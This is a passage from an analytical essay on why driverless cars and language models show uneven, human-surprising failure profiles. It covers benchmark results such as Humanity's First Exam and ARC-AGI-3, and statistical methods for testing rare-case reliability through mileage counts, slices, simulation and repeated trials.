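Events since then have mostly fitted that forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Three months later, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet tackled. But Moravec had expected robots to clean bathrooms and cook from fresh ingredients by about 2010.

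Household robots are improving, though. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed the whole task in 56% of trials.

Another company, Sunday, did better with a narrower task. According to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, its robot did 121 laundry-folding jobs in 20 unfamiliar homes, handling 1,860 items and working without remote control for 99.8% of the time. The 99.8% is a share of working time, so it doesn't show how many jobs succeeded. If each job took an hour, the other 0.2% would be about 15 minutes. People stepped in for less than three minutes on average, so they would have done so at least five times.

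Some of the difficulty comes from the robots' bodies. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises a reporter's test of cleaning robots that people pilot remotely. On its first visit, the robot kept stalling on the front stairs, which the company blamed on overheating in the remote operator's equipment. On the second visit, it left taps dripping and knocked things over. Because a person was in control, a lack of human-like intelligence can't fully explain the mistakes.

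Evolutionary age is also a poor guide to which physical skills robots learn first. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats laundry as a harder test than sprinting, although running evolved long before hands. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence offers a different explanation. It considers the biggest challenge to be generalisation rather than agility or dexterity. Generalisation means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. A robot can practise sprinting on much the same surface every time, but to be useful at laundry it has to work in homes that all differ.

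The amount of training data may matter more than either evolution or dexterity. Language models could learn from a vast supply of existing text, but robot companies have to produce many of their own examples. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train robots. Such examples can replace a great deal of programming. Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that a single learned model replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for controlling a robot's movement.

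Figure's home trials give some direct evidence for this view. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9% of trials, compared with 56% for the model trained with it. The tasks were equally old in evolutionary terms for both models, so if nothing else differed, the data must account for the improvement. This result is compatible with Erdil's view that the supply of data is a second factor alongside evolution.

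Feedback may explain AI's progress in mathematics better than evolution does. Narayanan points out that a chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately whether it won, while nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Mathematics resembles chess here because computers can check formal proofs. Narayanan also wrote in January 2026 that AI was still far from replacing human expertise in open-ended fields such as scientific research. The Navier–Stokes result makes that claim harder to defend for mathematics, but it fits his point about feedback.

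Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox, but Narayanan notes that people stopped citing it after 2012 or 2013, when deep learning greatly improved object recognition. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, but researchers had not yet begun running it on graphics chips. Vision remains a relative weakness, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, a 2026 test of questions that people find easy.

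### Can driving data separate the explanations?

Shortcut learning could explain the mistake with the towed pickup, since a misleading cue may have caused it. Moravec's paradox could also apply, because people understand towing easily. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about other failures.

The paradox can apply to hand-written software, while shortcut learning applies only to the learned parts. Engineers who write rules may leave out knowledge that they don't notice they are using, as Minsky found with the blocks. Uber's system discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed. Drivers know without being told that an object crossing the road is still crossing it after they recognise it as a bicycle. Minsky's observation may therefore help to explain this design mistake, which shortcut learning can't explain.

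Comparing companies would provide another test. If failures come from shortcuts, they should depend heavily on the training data, so cars trained on different data should often fail in different situations. The paradox suggests that all the cars will have trouble with similar tasks, the ones attentive people find easy. Adding examples that contradict the misleading cue should also reduce failures caused by a shortcut. If the car lacks a broader understanding of the situation, fixing one version of the problem may leave it failing at others. Waymo's closed-lane failures continued after its June update, which fits a lack of understanding, but an inadequate fix for a shortcut would look the same.

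A better test would start with a list of driving situations chosen without looking at where cars had failed. Researchers could show people short clips of each and measure how quickly and accurately they decided what the car should do. Companies would supply their cars' error rate per encounter and the number of training examples for each situation. If cars did worse in the situations people found easiest, even after researchers adjusted for the amount of training data, that would be good evidence for the paradox.

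Public data are not detailed enough for this. Most of the seven cases also involve situations that are both easy for people to understand and rare on the road, so we can't tell from them whether the failures are better explained by Moravec's paradox or by scarce data. Common situations are more informative. An attentive driver can easily tell that the car ahead is slowing down, and driverless cars meet this situation constantly. Waymo's cars run into the vehicle ahead far less often than human drivers do. Distracted drivers account for part of that difference, but the cars are clearly good at a perceptual task that is easy for people and common in the cars' training data.

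## Do language models have the same uneven profile?

Driverless cars handle common situations very well, and most of their odd failures involve rare ones. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned mainly from text and do very different work. If they are uneven in a similar way, the pattern probably has little to do with driving. Researchers were already calling language models "jagged" in 2023, though the models they described are now obsolete.

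### Where the "jagged frontier" came from

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to three groups. One group worked without AI, one used GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), and one used GPT-4 after a short lesson in how to instruct it.

About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks for developing a new shoe, such as finding a neglected market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

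The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but details in the interview notes changed it. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4.

The researchers called the limit of what AI could do a "jagged frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. Their experiment shows that GPT-4 had a gap in its abilities that many consultants didn't notice. It can't show how common such gaps were, since the researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail. It also measured people working with GPT-4, so some of the lost accuracy came from consultants accepting a wrong answer they might have avoided alone.

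Andrej Karpathy, who had co-founded OpenAI and led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, popularised the related term "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. His examples included models that could solve hard mathematical problems but would give 9.11 as larger than 9.9.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The best recent evidence comes from Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

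The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers had written the questions in groups of four close variants. Under a stricter measure, a model got credit for a group only if it answered each variant correctly on all four tries. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right for only about 70% of the groups (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). The actual figure was 92.4%, because the model kept failing the same few questions, about 11 of the 544, and almost never failed the others. Its mistakes were repeatable, like those of the two cars that hit the same towed pickup. Most of the other models were less predictable. On average, about half of their shortfall came from questions they failed every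 time, and the rest from questions they sometimes got right.

People also made mistakes. Four people tried the original question from each group, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 90.8% of individual answers were right. The best models were therefore more accurate than a typical person on a single try. Nobody tested whether people could answer all four variants correctly four times. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would have a 68% chance of getting all four variants right once.

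Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual errors. Most of these came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounting objects (23%). The figures cover all 18 models, including some small ones. Another language model assigned the causes, and a second model that repeated the work put the visual share at 72%.

### How the choice of questions shapes the result

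The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. At least one model also had to fail each variant. The researchers required that a failure seem absurd, and they later removed any group of questions if fewer than three of the four people had solved the original. The test was therefore bound to contain questions that were easy for people and hard for at least one model of early or mid-2026.

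The error rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use. Suppose that one simple question in 50 would be answered wrongly by at least one model on the original panel, and that the test samples only from those questions. A newer model that fails 3% of the test questions, and no other simple questions, would then get only about one simple question in 1,700 wrong. The test could also miss a new model's weaknesses, because it leaves out questions that the older models all answered correctly.

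The test does show how far gaps persist from one generation of models to the next. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and all of them still failed some. The remaining failures were uneven, with the 18 models averaging 98% on the original mathematical questions and 83% on the original vision questions. The earlier panel of models had failed questions of both kinds, so selection alone does not easily explain why newer models solved nearly all of one kind and fewer of the other.

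People showed the opposite pattern, with 76% accuracy on the mathematical questions and 84% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. These results support Moravec's paradox, but probably exaggerate it, because the questions were chosen for defeating leading models. Those models were already so good at arithmetic and logic that only fiddly questions could defeat them, and people make mistakes on fiddly questions too. A visual question could defeat a model and still be trivial for a person. The human figures also come from a larger set of candidate questions than the models' figures, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

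### A gap that closed in eight months

For most of 2026, a set of puzzle games seemed to show an even clearer contrast between people and AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.5% in March.

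The Foundation included a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so many people presumably failed some of the games. Models lose points for extra moves. The score on a level is the square of the ratio of the human move count to the model's, so a model that finished every level in four times as many moves as the human baseline would score only about 6%.

The gap had closed by November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

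Part of the original gap may have come from the way the Foundation ran the test. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. Another setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

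The model could solve the game but couldn't show it under the standard conditions, which is an example of Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. That distinction doesn't explain every failure. When researchers gave an older model, Opus 4.6, a strategy designed by people, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that a language model reasons well where its training covered the subject and an automatic check could verify its answers. The paper rejects the description of these models as jagged. On its view, they look jagged to people only because human reasoning depends much less on already knowing the subject. The models' dependence on training would help explain how a gap can vanish so quickly, since a company that notices one can produce training examples for it.

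The Foundation had reason to suspect that models had practised on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours without being given it. No comparable evidence is public for the newer games. The best models may have improved at unfamiliar problems in general, or they may have practised on similar games, and the scores alone don't show which.

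Later results have weakened interpretations of earlier gaps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) treated language models' scores of under 20% on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, as a sign that the models relied on surface features instead of abstract reasoning. In December 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6%, by ARC Prize's count, and GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% by the following November. Smaller systems improved too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of the Foundation's open-source contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

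According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version in the series is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". There will therefore probably always be another gap to report. As long as any such tasks remain, a new version can begin with a large difference between people and machines, even if the tasks are becoming rarer.

### Proving theorems and judging research

Models have had more trouble judging research than producing some of it. In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous problems in mathematics. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human.

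Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around the model's score is about 50% to 70%, so the model was probably worse than the experts and may have been little better than guessing.

The experts disagreed fairly often, even though Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. A reader of the version of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The comparison is still useful because the researchers chose pairs that the experts were confident about, so the result doesn't depend on picking questions that models fail.

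Feedback could explain the difference, since computers can check formal proofs but not research proposals. Baig and colleagues describe both inventing and evaluating research ideas as hard to verify. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, was impressed by the model but expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

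### Do the models have one general ability?

One argument against calling language models uneven is that their scores on different tasks are closely correlated. If a model that is good at mathematics is usually also good at vision and language, one underlying factor may account for most of the differences between models. Psychologists use the same kind of reasoning to argue for general intelligence in people.

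Kelly and colleagues' results fit this idea. Strict consistency scores for mathematical and visual questions have a correlation of about 0.87 across the 18 models. Some of this correlation comes from including small, cheap models, which tend to do badly at everything, but it is still about 0.73 among the best nine.

A high correlation doesn't make the profile even, though. If five models scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and each scored exactly 30 points lower in vision, the correlation would be 1, but every model would have the same large gap. The real scores look a little like this, averaging 81% for mathematics and 54% for vision. The study of workplace tasks discussed earlier also found profiles of similar shape at different overall levels. A buyer can use a general factor to tell which model is better overall, but the models may still share weaknesses that people would not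 expect.

The factor also has limits. According to ARC Prize, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%, but on the newer games they scored 2.55% and 72.44%. The older scores alone would have been a very poor guide to the newer ones. Differences in the test setup could explain some of the gap between the newer scores, but probably not all of it.

A second objection is that gaps close too quickly to count as a lasting feature of AI. By the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 31% on visual questions, and Fable 5.2, released about ten weeks later, got 62%. This improvement is a good reason not to treat any particular weakness as permanent, but it is a weaker argument against unevenness, because Fable 5.2 still did better on mathematical questions, at 83%.

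A profile also looks uneven only in comparison with a human's. Three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one, and three of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. To something that rarely made such mistakes, people would seem to have an odd profile. Calling a profile alien here already means, in part, that it does not match a human's. This mismatch matters in practice because people choose which jobs to give the models, usually by guessing from what a person could do.

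Language models in late 2026 therefore have an uneven profile by human standards, most clearly in vision and in judgements that nobody can check automatically. The unevenness is much less extreme than in 2023, at least on simple text questions.

### Cummings's case for the comparison

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA safety adviser who wanted Waymo to release its Santa Monica video, argued in 2023 that cars and language models fail for the same reasons, though their similar profiles alone don't prove it. In her IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that the AI in cars works on the same principles as ChatGPT. Both make statistical guesses, one about the next word and the other about how to steer, and neither understands the situation. Reordering the words in a prompt can change a language model's answer, and a change in the angle of the sun may alter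 how a car behaves on the same stretch of road.

Cummings's best example is a crash in March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded that data. Cummings expected language models to have the same difficulty whenever the world did not match their training.

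*Humanity's First Exam* contains a close parallel. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise when the question had changed an important detail. The bus and the altered puzzle were both slightly different from something very common, and both systems responded to the common version. We would expect this pattern from shortcut learning, and it appeared in two quite different kinds of system.

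Other parts of the essay are less convincing. The first of its five lessons is that human error moves from driving to writing the software. A crash caused by programmers' mistakes is poor evidence about a language model, which does not run on their code. Cummings also reported that self-driving cars had rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of human-driven cars, but Teoh and colleagues later found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind at 0.6 times the rate for human-driven cars.

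Later evidence also counts against her claim that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information." The ARC-AGI-3 games give players neither the rules nor the goal, and GPT-6 Astra worked them out in fewer moves than most people needed. The games are much more predictable than a street, since nothing moves until the player does and the same action always has the same effect. But the result rules out a general inability to deal with missing information.

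### What cars and language models share

Driverless cars and language models both learn from examples that are mostly common cases, so mistakes on rare cases add little to the total error that training tries to reduce. This is the best reason to expect hidden gaps in both, and it doesn't depend on the details of either system.

Millions of people can use copies of the same language model on one day, just as hundreds of Waymo's cars can run the same software. The copies of a language model are less likely to fail together, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one user may get a right answer and the next a wrong one. But when a model fails a question every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with a few, nearly everyone who asks that question will get a wrong answer.

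Models from different companies can have the same weakness. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three. Nobody has established why. The companies may have trained on similar material, or that variant may just be harder for any system that processes images the way these models do. The public record does not show whether Waymo's and Tesla's cars share weaknesses in this way.

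### How much the differences matter

| Difference | Driverless cars | Language models | How far it weakens the inference from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Several modules, a detailed map and written rules | One large learned network, often with other software around it | A lot |
| Range of tasks | Driving, in places the company has chosen | Almost anything a user asks | Hardly at all |
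| Time | A decision within a fraction of a second | Usually seconds or minutes | A lot for text, little for images |
| Training material | Mostly driving | Text on nearly every subject | A lot for common sense, less for vision |

How a system is built matters most in the failures that investigators understand best. A language model has nothing like Uber's rule for discarding an object's history, Cruise's lane map or Waymo's separate software for predicting and planning around buses, so these failures are almost no help in predicting what it will get wrong. The comparison is closer for an agent, a language model that uses tools and takes actions, because an agent also has several parts that can work badly together. The setup's large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the software around the model can matter.

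The narrowness of driving supports the inference from cars to language models. Waymo can keep its cars off flooded roads and freeways, and it sends them through the same cities every day. If a system that does one job in chosen places still has gaps that surprise its makers, we should expect at least as many in a system that accepts almost any request. This difference in scope does prevent us from comparing failure rates, since language models have no equivalent of crashes per million miles.

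Extra reasoning time helps language models much more in some areas than in others. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon with little reasoning and then with a lot. Its strict score on mathematical questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A car that has to decide at once is therefore a misleading guide to how a model handles a text problem it can work through slowly. The comparison is fairer when a model has misread an image, because thinking for longer seldom corrects the mistake.

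The strongest reason to doubt the fourth premise, that other AI systems learn in the same way, is probably the breadth of language models' training text. People have written a great deal about tow trucks, floods and the law on school buses. A driving system trained mostly on recordings of traffic may never have learned that a towed vehicle has to follow the truck, while a language model's training text very likely includes the idea many times. Gaps in driving systems' everyday knowledge are therefore weak evidence about language models. But learning about an object from text is different from recognising it in a picture, and the vision results suggest that training on broad text does not fully make up for weak perception.

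### Cars that run on multimodal models

Some developers are making the two kinds of system more alike. A multimodal model takes in images or video as well as text, and it can learn to drive. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental multimodal model built on Google's Gemini that turned camera images directly into a planned path. A car using such a model would have fewer separate parts and would start with much of what a language model learns from text. This would remove most of two of the four differences, but the car would still have only one job and very little time to act.

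For such a car the inference would be considerably stronger, and it would work both ways. The largest cause of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* was misjudging positions, directions and paths, and a car needs to judge all three. The models in that test saw still images, many computer-generated, while a car has continuous video and may have lidar, so their error rates would not carry over directly.

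None of this changes what we can learn from the seven explained failures, because their public explanations do not attribute any of them to a multimodal model. If a driving model built from a general multimodal model misread a row of cones, its makers could show the general model the same images and see whether it made the same mistake.

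## How can a system with good averages and odd failures be tested?

The most direct way to test a driverless car is to let it drive and count the failures. For something as rare as a death, the count may stay at zero for a long time. Under a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* miles, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per mile.

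### What mileage can show

The rule assumes that failures happen independently at a rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then *e*^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or *λ* ≈ 3/*n*. A car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of driving *n* miles without a failure.

American roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to an early estimate in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). To show that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death (3 divided by the national rate).

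*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, made the same calculation when the death rate was 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, more than any company then had, would need 12.5 years to drive that far, day and night at 25 mph. Google's project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, nearly the required distance. But the rule applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's headline count of about three serious crashes combines deaths with serious injuries. A single death would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to 465 million miles.

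Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 2.2 for human drivers in the same cities. The record therefore doesn't rule out a fatal crash rate nearly three times that of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to answer harder questions.

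| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Waymo has now driven further than any of the distances in the injuries column, so mileage alone can support its claim to injure fewer people. Showing that it also causes fewer deaths would take much more driving. Even the 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 would need more than 11 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph to cover the required 11 billion miles. A larger safety advantage would take fewer miles to demonstrate, but the human death rate used for comparison also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

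These calculations treat a car's mileage as the only evidence of its safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, says it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence people already had in the car, since nobody would develop one without many precautions.

How confident engineers can be after a road test depends partly on how confident they were before it. Suppose a new car is either sound, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or flawed, with 5. Engineers who were 90% sure that it was sound would be 99% sure after 50 million miles without a death. Engineers who started at 50% would reach only 92%, and would need evidence beyond those 50 million miles to be more confident.

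### A weakness that barely changes the average

A slice is a subset of situations, such as meeting a stopped school bus, for which testers measure performance separately. A system can perform very badly in a rare slice with little effect on its overall result. The numbers in the table below are invented, and human drivers in it fail equally often in every slice.

| | Share of encounters | Human failures per 100,000 encounters | Automated failures per 100,000 encounters |
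|---|---|---|---|
| One rare situation | 0.01% | 1 | 20 |
| Everything else | 99.99% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Overall | 100% | 1 | 0.202 |

The automated system fails 20 times as often as people do in the rare situation, but this weakness only changes its overall failure rate from 80% below the human rate to 79.8% below.

If testers record the rare situation separately, they can expect one failure in every 5,000 encounters with it. By the rule of three, 15,000 encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A single failure would be weak evidence that the system is worse than human drivers in this situation, because human drivers would have a 14% chance of at least one. Two or more would be strong evidence, because human drivers would have a 1% chance of that many. The automated system would have about an 80% chance of failing at least twice.

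The situation makes up one in 10,000 encounters, so it would take 150 million encounters of all kinds in ordinary driving to produce those 15,000. At one encounter a mile, that is more than half the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

Testers who looked only at the overall rate would need far more. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the amount of driving that has an 80% chance of revealing a real difference at 95% confidence:

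*n* = *λ*(1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*²

Here *λ* is the system's true failure rate and *d* is its distance from the rate used for comparison. Distinguishing 0.202 failures per 100,000 encounters from 0.2 would take about 32 billion encounters, roughly 200 times as many as with separate records. Even then, the testers would have to know exactly how often the system would fail without the weakness.

Keeping a separate record for each slice produces false alarms. If a company tracked 1,000 slices with 15,000 encounters each, and its cars were exactly as good as people in all of them, about 10 slices would still show two or more failures by chance, and engineers would have to investigate each one. They also can't track a slice that nobody has thought to define.

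### What an update does to earlier evidence

The rule of three assumes that the same system drove all *n* miles, but Waymo regularly changes its cars' software. A hypothetical fleet that drove 4 million miles a week and got a new release every six weeks would log at most 24 million miles on each version. If earlier versions' miles didn't count, a record without a death could show only that the death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, about 12 times the national figure.

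A software update usually leaves most of the software unchanged, so discarding all the miles driven before it is too strict. But it is hard to know in advance which of those miles are still good evidence. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, and cars that had stopped for school buses began to drive off. The earlier miles were still good evidence that the cars could stay in their lanes, but not that they would remain stopped for a school bus.

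A regression test can catch some of these faults. Engineers run the new version through situations that the old one handled correctly and check whether it does worse in any of them. For the August release, a test of the prediction software alone might have shown an improvement. To catch the fault, the engineers would have had to run the whole system in a simulation with a stopped school bus until the bus retracted its stop arm.

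Companies can also release new software to a few cars first. This limits the harm from a fault, but the fault may take a long time to appear in a small group. In Austin, Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses roughly three times per million miles. At that rate, a trial group would need to drive about a million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one violation. A hundred cars each driving 150 miles a day would take more than two months to cover that distance.

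Waymo seems to have introduced the August release gradually, since it was not in wide use until mid-September. The first known violation was on 22 September. The car received no citation, but Waymo found the violation through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses with their stop arms out, and identified the fault. They sent out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and the last car received it 56 days after the first known violation.

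Monitoring by slice worked here because Waymo was already counting how often its cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo would not have found the fault by counting crashes, because the fault caused none.

Moving to a new city can also weaken earlier evidence. Waymo's comparison with human drivers up to June 2026 covers five metropolitan areas, but its robotaxis run in 15 cities. The other cities may have road layouts or signs that the cars have rarely encountered.

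### Scenario suites and simulation

Crash records arrive too late to decide whether a new release is ready. Waymo describes its comparison with human drivers as retrospective and uses other methods to judge readiness. Kalra and Paddock also recommended simulation and scenario tests to supplement driving.

A scenario suite is a list of situations with a standard the car has to meet in each, such as stopping for a child who runs out from between parked cars. Engineers can stage some on a closed track and run many more in simulation. Testers don't have to wait for rare situations to turn up by chance, so they could run the 15,000 encounters in the example without 150 million ordinary ones.

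A simulation reflects its makers' assumptions. If every towed vehicle in it followed straight behind the tow truck, it would never have exposed the fault that made two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup.

Engineers can also calculate risk from its parts. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) divided driving into eight states, according to whether a car is at a junction, whether it is going fast and whether it needs to brake. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how often cars move between these states. When a hazard appears, the car's perception system may detect it in time, detect it late or miss it, and each outcome carries a different chance of an accident.

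Engineers can use a model like this to find which conditions contribute most to the total risk, and so where better perception would help most. But the model assumes that accidents happen only when a hazard requires braking, so it excludes the whole class of failures in which the car creates the danger by starting to move. The cars that drove off from school buses failed this way, as did the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman after stopping.

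Engineers can't list the scenarios that nobody foresaw, but they can estimate how often new ones will come up. Suppose a company has logged a million unusual encounters and sorted them into types, and 200 of those types have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type at about 200 in a million, or one in 5,000. The estimate assumes that future roads will resemble the log, and it doesn't predict what the new type will be or how the car will respond.

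### Comparison with an attentive driver

Engineers can also run the same simulated scene with a model of an attentive driver, such as Waymo's NIEON, in place of the car. Comparing the two can reveal that the car did badly in a collision that crash statistics would count as someone else's fault.

A simulation's result depends on where it begins, as the dispute over the child in Santa Monica showed. Collision models are also little help when a car enters an empty closed lane, because there may be nothing to hit.

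The choice of cases can hide odd failures too. Waymo (2023) lists among its evidence reconstructions of fatal crashes, in which engineers simulate a real crash with the automated system in place of one of the drivers. This is a good way to test whether the system avoids the mistakes that kill people now. But the cases come from human drivers' failures, so a system with very different strengths and weaknesses from a human's could pass them all and still have trouble with a row of cones.

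### Searching for failures

Engineers can use a computer program to search for situations that make the system fail. The program changes details of a simulated scene, such as the speed of another car or the angle of the sun, and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to a collision. A scene with ten details and ten settings for each has 10 billion versions. A million random trials would cover at most one in 10,000 of them, while a search can concentrate on the versions that already look dangerous.

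The search works best when near misses lead gradually to a crash, but some faults give no such warning. Waymo's software either classified a waiting car as blocking a bus or it did not, and a car could have looked safe just before it drove off. The program also needs a definition of failure, so a search for collisions would miss a car that entered a closed lane without hitting anything.

A search can prove that a failure is possible, but engineers need data from real roads to estimate how often the unusual combination of speed, light and position that causes it will occur.

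### Small changes to the same task

A system that passes a test may have learned something specific to how the test presents the task. Testers can check for this by changing details that shouldn't matter. *Humanity's First Exam* did this with close variants of questions that people find easy.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did the same for AI agents. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. In separate tests, they changed the format of dates and data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. They then divided each model's accuracy under the changed conditions by its original accuracy and capped the result at 1.

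Most models handled failing tools and altered formats well, but many did worse when the instructions reworded a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". A human assistant would probably have much more trouble with a broken tool than with new wording, so these models' abilities were uneven by human standards. The latest models generally handled rewording somewhat better.

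This method covers only tasks similar to those testers already have. Like tests for shortcuts, it works only if testers change the right detail.

### Success once and success every time

Testers can find a different weakness by repeating exactly the same task, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They can't tell from a single average whether an agent is inconsistent in this way or always fails the same tasks.

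Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts. If every task has the same 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task is 0.9^5, or 59%. If the agent instead always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the chance for a randomly chosen task is 90%. Many agents will fall between these two cases.

| How an agent reaches 90% accuracy | At least one success in five attempts | Five successes in five attempts | Outcome consistency |
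|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 99.999% | 59% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the others | 99.98% | 66% | 0.68 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the others | 90% | 90% | 1 |

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@*k*, and the chance of succeeding every time pass^*k*. The last column is a measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. For a task with success rate *p*, it equals (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The table shows the average over all tasks.

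The remedy depends on how the agent fails. An agent that fails at random will usually succeed if it tries again, provided someone can recognise a wrong result and the first attempt did no damage. Retrying doesn't help an agent that always fails the same tasks, but the company can find those tasks and keep the agent away from them, as Waymo kept its cars off freeways.

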